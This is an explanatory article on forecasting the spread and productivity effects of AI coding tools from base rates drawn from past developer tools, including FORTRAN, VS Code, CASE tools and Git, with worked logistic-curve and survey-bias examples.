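# Developer tool adoption histories as base rates for forecasting AI coding automation

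## How past tools can be used to forecast a new one

Developer tools are programs that people use to write, test and run other programs. Several have changed everyday software work since the 1950s. Compilers translate human-readable instructions into machine code. Version control systems record every change to a program, so that many people can work on it at once. Continuous integration servers build and test each change automatically. Cloud computing lets a company rent computers instead of buying them, and containers package a program with everything it needs to run. AI coding tools are the newest developer tools. Some suggest the next few lines while a developer types, and coding agents carry out multi-step tasks by editing files and running commands.

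A forecaster can estimate how fast a new tool will spread, and how much it will change its users' output, from the history of older tools. That history provides a base rate, which is how often, how fast or by how much something happened across a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Much of the theory behind this method comes from psychologists who studied predictions of book sales and building schedules, and from economists who studied the spread of farm seed.

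### The outside view

Suppose a publisher wants to know how many copies a new novel will sell. The publisher can consider the book's author, style and plot, as well as how other novels have sold. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) argued that people rely mainly on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty, and give too little weight to how similar cases turned out. They later called predicting from the details the inside view and predicting from similar cases the outside view. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, inside-view forecasts are too optimistic because they are based on plans and scenarios.

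This badly distorts forecasts of how long a project will take. A building opens on schedule only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a textbook, whose members all expected to finish in about two years. One of them, an expert who knew the record of similar teams, had guessed much the same as everyone else. When asked about those teams moments later, the expert recalled, according to *The outside view*, that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight.

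A forecaster can keep what the case teaches and still correct for the class. In the procedure that Kahneman and Tversky proposed, an editor picks a class of comparable books, finds its average sales, makes an intuitive guess about the new book, and then judges how well such guesses have predicted sales. Say the guess is 12,000 copies and the class average is 4,000. The editor expects to pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives 0.6, a rough stand-in for the correlation between guesses and outcomes. The corrected forecast starts at the class average and moves 60% of the way towards the guess:

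4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

An editor who ranked manuscripts no better than chance would score zero, and should forecast 4,000 for every book.

Forecasts made this way almost never pick out a runaway success. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, but argued that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly calling many ordinary cases exceptional. They applied the same reasoning to the range around a forecast. With a correlation of 0.4, the range for one book should be 92% as wide as the range for its whole class, so even fairly useful knowledge of the case adds little precision. People usually give far narrower ranges. Kahneman and Tversky cited a review of many studies by other psychologists, in which ranges meant to contain the truth 98% of the time typically missed it more than 25% of the time.

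Kahneman and Tversky offered their procedure as a suggestion and had not tested it systematically. Planners later adopted it for public works under the name reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use in project management, on a tram line in Edinburgh.

Choosing the reference class takes judgement. For a new novel, all hard-cover novels make a large but loose class, while books by the same author are closer matches but may not cover the range of possible results. Forecasters disagree in the same way about which past technologies AI coding tools resemble. When cases look too different to compare, it can help to measure a different quantity. Development projects in different industries, for example, are easier to compare by percentage cost overrun than by total cost. Similarly, developer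 tools can be compared by years and percentages instead of revenue or numbers of users.

### Four quantities to forecast

Forecasting how fast a tool will change software work requires estimating at least four numbers. Adoption is the share of developers, projects or firms that use the tool, and two of the numbers describe its timing. Two more describe what happens after people adopt the tool.

Lead time is the number of years from a tool's first release until about 10% of its potential users have adopted it. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, used the same 10% mark to date the arrival of hybrid seed in different parts of the United States. Some parts of Iowa had planted 10% of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948. The South lagged mainly because breeders had to develop separate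 hybrids for each region, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. A long lead time can therefore mean that a usable product did not yet exist, so the choice of "first release" matters a great deal. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, had the same problem and had to define explicit start and end points to compare cases. The early phase of their 16 energy technologies lasted 22 years on average.

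The 10-to-90 time is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of potential users. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, estimated it from 1,750 national histories of 112 technologies. Their median speed corresponds to 27.5 years. Newer technologies spread faster, and the most recent in the data, which reached the market in 2011, had a median of 7.2 years. Times also vary widely between technologies. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, cites 10.5 years for one change of steel furnaces and 58 years for synthetic fibres. Greene and colleagues tried several combinations of technology and country traits, which explained at most 32% of the differences in speed. Their data also favour technologies that succeeded, so they can help forecast how fast a successful tool will spread but are of little use for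 forecasting whether a new tool will succeed.

Depth of use is how much of the relevant work adopters do with the tool. Almost no farmer in Griliches's data planted a whole crop of hybrid corn on the first try. A developer may open a new tool once a month or work in it all day, and a firm may buy licences that its staff rarely touch. This gap between buying and using is called the assimilation gap. Depth can follow a different path from adoption. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* covers about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and finds that the usual S-shaped curve doesn't fit when the measure includes how intensively people use a technology.

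Output gain is the change in finished work that a person, team or firm delivers after adopting a tool. It differs from task speedup, which is how many times faster someone finishes a single task. If a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and a tool doubles their coding speed, the tool saves 15% of the week. Using that time for more work of the same mix raises the developer's output by about 18%. The effect on the whole industry also depends on how many developers adopt the tool. If 60% adopt one that raises their output by 10%, total output rises by about 6%, assuming adopters and non-adopters had the same average output beforehand.

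### The adoption curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and level off. The standard description of this S shape is the logistic curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the tool by time t, in years. K is the ceiling, the share at which adoption settles. The midpoint m is the time when adoption reaches half of K, and r is the growth rate per year, which sets how steep the curve is. The constant e is about 2.718.

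Rearranging the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(p / (K − p)) = r(t − m)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the ratio between those who have adopted and those who still will. It climbs by r every year. Two surveys at dates t₁ and t₂ therefore give the growth rate, once the forecaster has assumed a ceiling:

r = [ln(p₂ / (K − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (K − p₁))] / (t₂ − t₁)

The ratio grows 81-fold, from 1/9 at 10% of the ceiling to 9 at 90%, so the 10-to-90 time is ln 81 / r, or about 4.4 / r.

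In an invented example, a tool came out in 2010, and surveys found that 20% of developers used it in 2014 and 60% in 2018. The forecaster assumes that everyone will eventually use it, so K is 100%. The two logarithms are ln(20/80) = −1.39 and ln(60/40) = 0.41. Their difference, 1.79, divided by four years gives r = 0.45, and the 10-to-90 time is 9.8 years. On the same line, the midpoint falls in early 2017 and the 10% mark in early 2012, so the lead time from the 2010 release is a little over two years.

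Small survey errors can change the estimate considerably. If the 2018 survey had found 55%, the 10-to-90 time would have been 11.1 years; if it had found 65%, the time would have been 8.8 years. The estimate also depends on the assumed ceiling, and setting K at 80% lowers it to 8.0 years. Because a logistic curve can be drawn through any two rising points below its ceiling, the calculation cannot test whether adoption follows a logistic curve.

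The adoption ceiling is hardest to estimate early on, when forecasts are most useful. Suppose a tool goes from 2% to 4% of developers in a year. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take 6.2 years if the ceiling is 100% of developers and 5.4 years if it is 20%, so a fivefold difference in the ceiling changes the implied speed only slightly. In Wagenvoort's simulations, standard fitting methods underestimated the ceiling on average, and this bias could persist even when 30% of the curve was visible. Improvements to a developer tool could also raise its ceiling, as Griliches expected better hybrids to do for corn.

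Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, advises treating S-curves as regularities in data, not as laws or explanations of why people adopt. S-curves still have some predictive value. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, tested forecasts on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Their point forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even when adoption had reached only 5%. That accuracy came from a more flexible curve, whose two halves need not mirror each other. The two-point logistic estimate is cruder, and its main merit is that it works with the sparse figures available for most developer tools.

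### What the percentages count

Adoption figures may be shares of developers, projects or firms, and the three can differ widely for the same tool at the same time. If five of the 100 developers at every firm use a tool, adoption is 100% of firms but 5% of developers. A forecaster who took the first survey point from developers and the second from firms would mistake the difference for rapid growth. In Griliches's figures for Iowa, the share of farmers who had tried hybrid corn ran ahead of the share of acreage planted with it, while the share of farmers who planted only hybrid corn lagged behind. Adoption speeds can differ as well. Greene and colleagues found that technologies bought by individuals spread faster than those bought by firms, but the order reversed when they compared technologies of similar unit size.

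Counts of projects usually come from repositories. A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. Each saved set of changes is a commit, which records its author's name and the date. A pull request is a proposal to add commits to the shared code, and other developers typically review it before merging (accepting) it. Many tools leave traces in a repository, such as a settings file, so researchers can tell when a project adopted a tool without asking anybody. But repository counts don't measure the number of developers, because one developer may own dozens of abandoned repositories and a single repository may hold the work of thousands of people.

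Many surveys of developers are opt-in, meaning they record whoever chooses to answer, often through a link on a website, instead of drawing a random sample. People who follow new tools closely may be more likely to respond. If users of a tool are always twice as likely to answer as non-users, r is unaffected, because the ratio of users to non-users doubles in both surveys and the extra ln 2 cancels in the subtraction that gives r. In the invented example above, the curve would be about a year and a half too early but have the right slope. A change in who answers would bias r. If the 2014 sample was representative and users became twice as likely to answer by 2018, the true share in 2018 was about 43%, and the 10-to-90 time was 16 years instead of 9.8.

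Changing the wording of a survey question can distort a trend just as much. Suppose a 2014 survey asked developers whether they used the tool every week, and the 2018 survey asked whether they had used it in the past year. If only 45% were weekly users in 2018, then measured by weekly use in both years, the tool would take 14.8 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, and adoption looks faster only because the question changed.

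### Study designs for output

Researchers also measure output by counting commits and merged pull requests, though a commit may change one character or ten thousand lines. Whatever the measure, a researcher has to estimate what a tool's users would have produced without it. Simply comparing users with non-users can mislead, because early adopters are often keener or better funded. A randomised trial gives the tool to randomly chosen developers or tasks, so it can show the average effect on the people and work in the trial. A before-and-after comparison with a control group subtracts the change in output among non-adopters from the change among adopters. It can show the tool's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. An instrumental variable, such as the order in which a firm happens to hand out licences, affects output only by changing who adopts the tool. It can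 show the tool's effect on the people whose adoption it changed.

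## Compilers, programming environments and tools that failed to spread

IBM released the FORTRAN programming language and its compiler in April 1957. It surveyed its customers within five months and again the following spring, so FORTRAN has unusually early figures for both adoption and output. The figures are impressive, but they come from the seller and cover about 60 sites, all with the same model of computer.

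### What FORTRAN replaced

Backus (1981), who led the FORTRAN project, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that almost all programmers before 1954 wrote in machine language or assembly language. Assembly language gives each machine instruction a short name, but the programmer must still write out every one. To add two numbers and multiply the sum by a third, a programmer had to write separate instructions to load the first number, add the second, multiply by the third and store the result. In FORTRAN the same job takes one line, X = (A + B) * C.

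*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes the six stages in which the compiler did this translation. The compiler first read each statement and turned the arithmetic into instructions in the right order. It then produced the instructions for loops and lists, as if the computer, an IBM 704, had unlimited index registers, the small stores that track a position in a list. The third stage merged the instructions from the first two stages, and the fourth estimated which parts of the program would run most often. The fifth used those estimates to fit the program into the three index registers the computer actually had. The last stage assembled the finished program.

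Most of this complexity served to make the translated programs fast. Earlier systems that made programming easier had slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, and most programmers in 1954 doubted that a machine could write efficient code. Backus thought that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. But customers had good reason to want it, because programmers usually cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up a quarter to half of the machine's time.

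In late 1954 and early 1955 the team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. The estimate stayed at six months until the team finished the compiler more than two years later. An adoption curve that starts in April 1957 leaves out this delay.

### What FORTRAN did to output

Backus and colleagues described a programmer who, after a one-day course and some time with the manual, wrote a job in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, so the programmer found the faulty statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. Backus and colleagues warned that a single job chosen by a system's authors is seldom a good measure of the system's usefulness.

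That job produced about 21 machine instructions per FORTRAN statement. *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gives an average of seven, excluding subroutines (ready-made code shared by many programs). Neither ratio measures task speedup, because a FORTRAN statement may take more thought than a machine instruction.

Costs at the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, are more informative. The company had kept careful records of programming time and of the computer time it spent on debugging. Each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much in FORTRAN as in assembly language. The two methods produced programs of about the same length, so a whole program should also have cost about a quarter as much. Programming and debugging by hand usually made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, which implies a total saving of roughly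 38% to 56%.

The Service Bureau did not randomly assign jobs to FORTRAN or hand coding. Backus (1957), in *Present Status of FORTRAN*, told a colleague that the programs customers still wrote by hand were most often their few very large, complicated ones. If the Service Bureau divided its work the same way, part of the fourfold difference came from using FORTRAN on easier jobs. Customers' own estimates also varied widely, from a half to a tenth of the time and money programming had taken before.

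Cost comparisons also leave out programs that nobody would have attempted in machine code. Some early users were writing programs to play chess and prove theorems in geometry, and felt that this would have been virtually impossible in machine code.

### How fast FORTRAN spread

By September 1957, IBM's representatives had reported on 35 sites with a 704. Nine sites lacked hardware that FORTRAN needed, and three had special problems that it was not meant for. Of the other 23, 70% used FORTRAN for at least a fifth of their programs and 35% for at least half. If all 35 sites count as potential users, those shares fall to about 46% and 23%. FORTRAN had passed the 10% mark on either count, so its lead time was under five months.

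IBM surveyed 26 sites in April 1958. More than half of them used FORTRAN for over half of their problems, and almost all used it for some. Later that year, Backus reported that FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the roughly 60 sites equipped to use it. The surveys don't give a reliable time from 10% to 90% adoption, because the first covered programs and the second covered problems, and the sites may not have been the same.

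Software ideas usually took much longer to reach users. In slides on how software technologies mature, Pfleeger (1998) gave an average of 17 years from an idea to the point where it could be popularised, with a range of 11 to 23 years. The last stage, from a developed technology to wide availability, took 7.5 years. FORTRAN was quick even when measured from Backus's proposal in late 1953. But Laning and Zierler had a simple compiler for algebra running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by 1954, and counting from then would put the lead time for compilers at about three years.

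Several things made it unusually easy for FORTRAN to spread. IBM sent the compiler to every 704 site, one decision could change the habits of a whole computer centre, and a users' organisation already helped the sites exchange programs. Far less is known about FORTRAN's use on other machines. About 265 sites with the smaller IBM 650 had asked for a version by 1958, but Backus did not know how much they used it.

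### Programming environments

An integrated development environment (IDE) combines an editor, a compiler and tools for finding errors in one program. Researchers had IDEs for languages such as Interlisp and Smalltalk in the 1970s, but these environments ran on expensive machines. In 1983 Borland brought the idea to cheap personal computers with Turbo Pascal, which cost $49.95. When its compiler found an error, the editor opened at that point in the code. Microsoft bundled several of its programming tools as Visual Studio in 1997, and IBM released Eclipse as free, open-source software in 2001. In 2015 Microsoft released a preview of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a free editor with add-ons that provide many of the functions of an IDE.

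No consistent survey covers all those decades, so IDEs as a group have no reliable 10-to-90 time. For VS Code, an opt-in survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, provides a usable curve. Respondents can name several editors and environments. About 7% named VS Code in 2016, 35% in 2018, 51% in 2019 and 71% in 2021. Growth then slowed, and its share reached 76% in 2025. In 2018, VS Code was level with Visual Studio, at 34%, and well ahead of Eclipse, at 19%.

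With a ceiling of 76%, the 2016 and 2019 figures give a growth rate of about 1.0 per year and a 10-to-90 time of 4.4 years. The same curve gives 71% for 2021, matching the survey. A forecaster in 2019 who assumed that everyone would eventually use VS Code would have predicted about 86% for 2021. The lead time was roughly a year. These developers were mostly switching from another editor, which was free and required little learning. The times therefore describe how fast a product can win an established market, and a new kind of tool may take much longer.

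Developers who adopt an IDE may also leave much of it unused. Many IDEs can automatically refactor code, which means changing its structure without changing what it does. For example, when a developer renames a function, the IDE can update every use of the old name. *How We Refactor, and How We Know It* (Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black, 2012) sampled code changes by four developers of Eclipse and eight developers of Mylyn, an Eclipse add-on, and checked whether each refactoring was done by hand or with a tool. The Eclipse group used a tool for 11% of refactorings and the Mylyn group for 9%, although these developers were building the environment that offered the feature.

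Twelve developers are a small sample, and other groups use automated refactoring more. *A Comparative Study of Manual and Automated Refactorings* (Negara et al., 2013) recorded 23 developers over 1,520 hours of programming and found that they did more than half of their refactorings by hand. By either figure, the share of developers who have an IDE would be a poor guide to how much of their refactoring is automated.

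### How much better tools save

Project managers have long needed to know how much labour better tools save, and some cost models include an estimate. COCOMO II, which Barry Boehm and colleagues developed at the University of Southern California (USC), predicts the effort for a software project from its size and circumstances:

Effort = A × Size^E × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₇

Effort is in person-months and size is in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E is usually a little above one, so large projects take more effort per line than small ones. USC's *COCOMO Reference Manual* sets the constant A at 2.45 for one version of the model. Each of the 17 multipliers, M₁ to M₁₇, adjusts the estimate for one circumstance, such as programmer ability or product complexity. A multiplier of 1.10 adds 10% to the effort.

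Boehm and colleagues (2000), in *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II*, gave these values for the use of software tools:

| Rating | Tools in use | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Editing, coding and debugging only | 1.17 |
| Low | Simple design and coding tools, with little integration | 1.09 |
| Nominal | Basic tools for the whole project, moderately integrated | 1.00 |
| High | Strong, mature tools for the whole project, moderately integrated | 0.90 |
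| Very high | Strong, mature tools, well integrated with the team's methods | 0.78 |

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so the modellers could use regression to estimate how each circumstance had affected effort on past projects. Their first attempt, on 83 projects, was unreliable. Some circumstances varied together, and one multiplier came out in the opposite direction to what experts expected. For the 2000 version, they used 161 projects and combined the regression results with experts' estimates, giving more weight to whichever was more precise for each multiplier. The values for tools therefore reflect both project data and expert judgment.

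Dividing 1.17 by 0.78 gives a productivity range of 1.5, so a project with the best tools should need a third less effort than the same project with the poorest. Moving up one tool rating raises productivity by 7% to 15%. Staff ability has a larger effect in the model, with a range of 2.0 for analysts and 1.76 for programmers.

The range for tools in COCOMO II is much smaller than FORTRAN's fourfold saving, partly because nearly all the projects it compares had compilers. Tool ratings are also relative to what was available at the time. Boehm's original 1981 model had almost the same range for tools, even though a project with excellent tools in 1981 might have rated poorly in 2000. The model can therefore help estimate what a firm gains by moving from poor tools to the best of its day, but not how much tools have raised productivity over several decades.

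### Brooks's limit

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers and their operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in technology or management would improve productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within ten years. He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself, such as deciding what a tax program must do in thousands of special cases. Accidental difficulties come from how people currently build software, such as keeping track of index registers.

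On this view, high-level languages such as FORTRAN were so valuable because they removed much accidental difficulty. Brooks called them the most powerful advance yet for software productivity, and wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain. By 1986 less of this difficulty was left. Removing the rest would bring a tenfold gain only if it took up more than nine-tenths of the effort, which Brooks doubted. Brooks also expected little from better editors, which would at most free programmers from simple mistakes. Several improvements together might still bring a tenfold gain, and Brooks recommended buying existing software, building prototypes, growing programs in small steps and training great designers.

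Brad Cox replied in *There Is a Silver Bullet* (1990) that the software industry could make such a leap if programmers stopped building everything from scratch and bought standard components, as manufacturers do. Brooks had also recommended buying instead of building, so the two disagreed less than Cox's title implies. They differed mainly on whether a market in components would count as a single development, and how soon it could arrive.

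In *Biting the Silver Bullet* (1992), David Harel attacked Brooks's division between essential and accidental difficulties. Harel argued that if Brooks had published the same essay in 1952, its pessimism would have looked foolish 40 years later, because many improvements together had transformed programming. He expected similar progress from diagrams precise enough for a computer to execute. Brooks replied in 1995 that accidental difficulties had dominated programming in the early 1950s, and that Harel had replaced a ten-year forecast with a 40-year one. Nearly ten years into his forecast, Brooks judged that no single development had brought the tenfold gain.

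Outside evidence is consistent with Brooks's forecast. In 1997, Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer wrote that the industry had been seeking a silver bullet for over four decades and still had many highly visible failures. But nobody had measured productivity across the industry well enough to test the forecast precisely, and people can disagree about what counts as a single development. The forecast is most useful as a warning against assuming that a large speedup on a task produces an equally large gain in output.

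### CASE tools

In the 1980s and early 1990s, many firms hoped for a large gain from computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools. Front-end CASE tools helped analysts draw diagrams of a firm's data and procedures and check them for consistency. Back-end tools helped with later work, such as generating program code from a design. Integrated CASE tools, such as Texas Instruments' Information Engineering Facility, covered the whole project. In principle, a firm could change the diagram and have the tool produce the new program.

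Many buyers of CASE tools hardly used them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study of CASE tools and techniques one year after their introduction, which found that 70% of the tools and techniques were never used, 25% were used by only one group and 5% were widely used, though not to capacity. Other surveys cited in the paper counted people or organisations instead. In more than 200 leading organisations, fewer than 25% of staff were using front-end tools, and only 24% of another 63 leading organisations were using CASE at all.

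Kemerer blamed part of the problem on learning. The first projects with a new tool were often slower than before, whereas managers expected productivity to stay the same at first and then improve. Industry analysts disagreed about how long the slump would last. One model predicted that productivity would return to normal in about six months, while another predicted that this would take more than a year for integrated tools and over two years for a mixture of products from different vendors.

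One trade publication advised firms to plan for half their normal productivity for six months, normal productivity for the next six, and a gain of 30% to 50% after that. On those figures, a team loses three months' worth of output in the first six months and needs six to ten months of higher productivity, after the first year, to make it up. A manager who judged the tool after one year would see only the lost output, even if the forecast was right. Kemerer found no published data on how CASE users learned, so nobody knew whether it was.

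The products also had faults. Around 1990, the software supplier Dun & Bradstreet spent a year evaluating more than 100 CASE products and found none robust enough for building its future packages.

*Why Are CASE Tools Not Used?* (Iivari, 1996) surveyed Finnish developers and found that they used CASE more when management supported it and less when they saw its use as voluntary. Those who used it more also reported better productivity and quality. CASE may have helped people who persisted with it, but developers who found it helpful would also have been more likely to keep using it. Requiring developers to use CASE could increase use without increasing output.

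### The assimilation gap

CASE could look successful when judged by ownership. MacDonell's survey of about 750 organisations in New Zealand, *Software Development, CASE Tools and 4GLs* (1993), found that many had CASE tools or fourth-generation languages (4GLs), which let programmers describe a report or screen without writing every step. This need not conflict with Kemerer's figures, which are for use rather than ownership.

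Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, developed a way to measure the assimilation gap between acquiring a tool and deploying it. They drew one curve for the cumulative share of organisations that had acquired the tool and another for the share that had deployed it. The second curve would follow closely behind the first if every buyer soon put the tool to use, so a wide distance between the curves indicates a large assimilation gap.

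In an invented example, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of firms own a tool at the end of four successive years, while 0%, 5%, 10% and 15% use it regularly. Sales figures alone would show steady growth. But over the four years, ownership adds up to 100 percentage points and regular use to 30, so use is 30% of what it would have been if every firm had started using the tool regularly when it bought the tool.

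Fichman and Kemerer compared CASE with 4GLs and relational databases, which store information in linked tables. The gap between acquisition and deployment was very large for CASE, and smaller but still statistically significant for the other two. The gap can widen if a tool becomes more valuable as more people use it, because firms may buy it early, expecting it to become the standard. It can widen further if the tool is also hard to learn, because many of those firms will be slow to put it to use. Relational databases became standard business software despite their gap, so a moderate gap is a poor reason to predict failure. Fichman and Kemerer advised researchers to record when organisations deploy a tool as well as when they acquire it, and warned against concluding from sales that a tool will inevitably become widely used.

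### Leaving out the failures

A forecaster who chooses past tools from memory will probably think of FORTRAN before any CASE product. Successes are easier to find, so they make up too much of the reference class (survivorship bias). The adoption speeds that Greene and colleagues estimated are biased toward successes in the same way, and averages like Pfleeger's also leave out technologies that never became popular.

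Suppose ten tools come out. Six reach 10% of developers, after one, two, three, four, six and eight years, and the other four never do. A forecaster who knows only about the six would give a similar new tool a 67% chance of reaching 10% within four years, but only 40% of all ten tools did so. The median time to reach 10% is three and a half years for the six successes and seven years for all ten. Leaving out the failures can also bias estimates of a tool's effect on output. If each of the six raised its users' output by 20% and the other four had no effect, the average gain would be 20% among the successes but 12% across all ten.

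Which failed tools a forecaster should include depends on what is already known about the new tool. Once 10% of developers use it, the forecaster can drop the four tools that never reached 10%. CASE had passed 10% of leading organisations by Kemerer's time, so it would stay in the reference class, and the forecaster would still have to allow for the chance that buyers stop using the new tool.

Nobody has a complete list of failed developer tools, so the size of the correction is uncertain. In the invented example, adding two failures to the six successes would put the chance of reaching 10% within four years at 50%, and adding ten would put it at 25%. A forecaster can try several plausible numbers of failures and give the resulting range.

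## Version control

Fewer than 2% of the professional developers surveyed by Stack Overflow (2022) worked without version control, whereas many firms that bought CASE tools hardly used them. Nearly all of the developers used the same system, Git. Surveys recorded Git's use growing from about 2% of developers to over 90%, so forecasts from its early years can be checked against most of the adoption curve. Researchers know much less about how it affected output.

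### The work it removes

Suppose two programmers copy the same file from a shared folder, edit it and save it back. Whoever saves second overwrites the other's changes. If a bug turns up a month later, neither can recover the version that worked. They could keep dated copies and combine their edits by hand, but this is slow and easy to get wrong.

Some early version control systems locked files to keep developers from overwriting each other's work. Stack Overflow's *Beyond Git* compares Microsoft's Visual SourceSafe to a library, because once a developer checked out a file, nobody else could edit it until that developer returned it. Most later systems let several people edit a file at once and then merge their work. To merge two copies, the program finds the most recent version they both came from, identifies what each person has changed since, and keeps both sets of changes where they don't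 overlap. Where both people changed the same lines, it marks a conflict for them to resolve.

Centralised systems keep a project's history on one server. Developers usually hold only the latest version, and everyone can see a change as soon as someone checks it in. Distributed systems, such as Git, copy the whole history to every developer's machine. A commit stays private until its author shares it. Developers can therefore save unfinished work, return to an earlier version or start a branch (a separate line of changes) without contacting the server, but they have more to learn and download.

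### From SCCS to GitHub

The Source Code Control System (SCCS), which Marc Rochkind described in 1975, was one of the first version control systems. The Revision Control System (RCS) followed in 1982. Both recorded the history of each file separately. The Concurrent Versions System (CVS) built on RCS in the mid-1980s and became the default, partly because it was free. Subversion, which was designed to succeed CVS, began to take off around 2002, according to DevX's *Git is the new Subversion*. Linus Torvalds wrote Git in 2005, and Mercurial, a similar distributed system, came out the same year. GitHub, which hosts Git repositories, opened in 2008.

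Git mostly took its users from older systems. In 2009, 57.5% of developers surveyed by the Eclipse Foundation, which oversees the Eclipse programming environment, mainly used Subversion, and another 20% used CVS. Git's adoption curve, like VS Code's, therefore shows how fast developers switched products and is weak evidence of how long version control itself took to spread. The measured adoption time depends heavily on the starting date, since Git reached 10% of developers in the Eclipse surveys between 2010 and 2011, five to six years after its release but about 35 years after Rochkind described SCCS, an early version control system.

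### How Git spread

The Eclipse surveys give the best early figures for Git's share. The Eclipse Foundation's *The Open Source Developer Report* (2009) shows that they asked developers to name one primary version control system, so a developer who used Subversion at work and Git for a hobby would probably have counted as a Subversion user. Git's share rose from 2.4% in 2009 to 6.8% in 2010, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Trends from the Eclipse Community Survey* (2010), and to 12.8% in *Trends from the Eclipse Community Survey 2011* (2011). InfoQ's *Eclipse Community Survey 2012* (2012) gives 27.6% for 2012. In 2014, 33.3% named Git and another 9.6% named GitHub, according to the *Eclipse Community Survey 2014 Results* (2014). Anyone who keeps code on GitHub uses Git, so the total was 42.9%.

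Stack Overflow's surveys cover the later years, with different questions. *Web Industry Insights 2017* (Buckler, 2017) gives Git's share in that year's survey as 69.2%. Stack Overflow listed Git among "other tools" until 2022 (*Asked and answered the results for the 2022 developer survey are here*, 2022). That year, it added a question that asked respondents for their primary version control systems and let them choose more than one.

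| Year | Survey | Git's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Eclipse | 2.4% | One primary system |
| 2010 | Eclipse | 6.8% | One primary system |
| 2011 | Eclipse | 12.8% | One primary system, Git or GitHub |
| 2012 | Eclipse | 27.6% | One primary system |
| 2014 | Eclipse | 42.9% | One primary system, Git or GitHub |
| 2017 | Stack Overflow | 69.2% | Use on projects |
| 2021 | Stack Overflow | Over 90% | Use, from a list of other tools |
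| 2022 | Stack Overflow | 93.9% | Any number of primary systems |

The 2021 figure comes from Stack Overflow's announcement of its 2022 survey. In 2022, 97% of professionals and 82% of people learning to code used Git, while 17% of the learners used no version control.

Surveys from the same year can disagree widely. In 2017, Git's share was 69% in Stack Overflow's survey, while 79% of respondents to a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used Git regularly. In 2009, Forrester (2010) surveyed 1,298 readers of the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, and one-third named Subversion as their primary system, compared with 57.5% in the Eclipse survey. The Eclipse respondents were mostly Java programmers who had visited the Eclipse website or heard about the survey online. Among those at companies with more than 5,000 employees, Subversion's share was only 41%, and commercial systems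 were more common.

Counting projects gives a third estimate of adoption. RedMonk's *DVCS and Git Usage in 2015* (2015) used an index of public projects, in which Git's share was already 11% in 2010. Distributed systems as a group rose from 32% of projects in 2012 to 43% in 2013, then stayed near that level until 2015. RedMonk thought abandoned projects probably explained the plateau. A project abandoned in 2006 will still be in Subversion or CVS today, even if all its developers now use Git.

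### One tool, two speeds

The two-point estimate depends heavily on which Eclipse surveys a forecaster uses. With a ceiling of 100%, the logarithms for 2009, 2012 and 2014 are −3.71, −0.96 and −0.29. From 2009 to 2012 the growth rate is 0.91 per year, which implies a 10-to-90 time of 4.8 years. From 2012 to 2014 it is 0.34 per year, which implies 13 years. Using only the first and last surveys gives 6.4 years.

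A forecaster in 2012 who extended the first line would have predicted that 70% of developers would use Git by 2014, but the survey found 43%. James McKay, a developer who preferred Mercurial, made public forecasts at the time that were first too low and then too high. McKay expected Git to score between 16% and 24% in 2012 and thought it could reach 25% at most. After it scored 27.6%, McKay wrote that Git would overtake Subversion in about a year if trends continued. Subversion was still 1.5 points ahead of Git and GitHub combined in the *Eclipse Community Survey Results for 2013* (2013) and fell behind only in the next survey.

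Some of the slowdown may come from an error in the 2012 figure, which both estimates use. If 27.6% was too high, it made adoption look too fast in the first period and too slow in the second. A true share of 22% would bring the two estimates to 5.4 and 9.0 years. The later samples were also small. *Eclipse Community Survey 2014* (Swift, 2014) reports 876 completed responses, about half as many as in 2010, and a changing mix of countries. Even if those responses were a random sample, chance error in the 2014 figure alone could put the second estimate anywhere from 11 to 16 years. A forecaster who overlooked the separate answer for GitHub would get 33 years.

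Some of the slowdown may also be real. A developer starting a new project can choose Git with almost no extra work, while a team with years of history in Subversion has to migrate that history to switch. If the easy cases switched first, growth would slow as mostly difficult ones remained. The surveys did not separate new projects from old ones, so they cannot confirm this.

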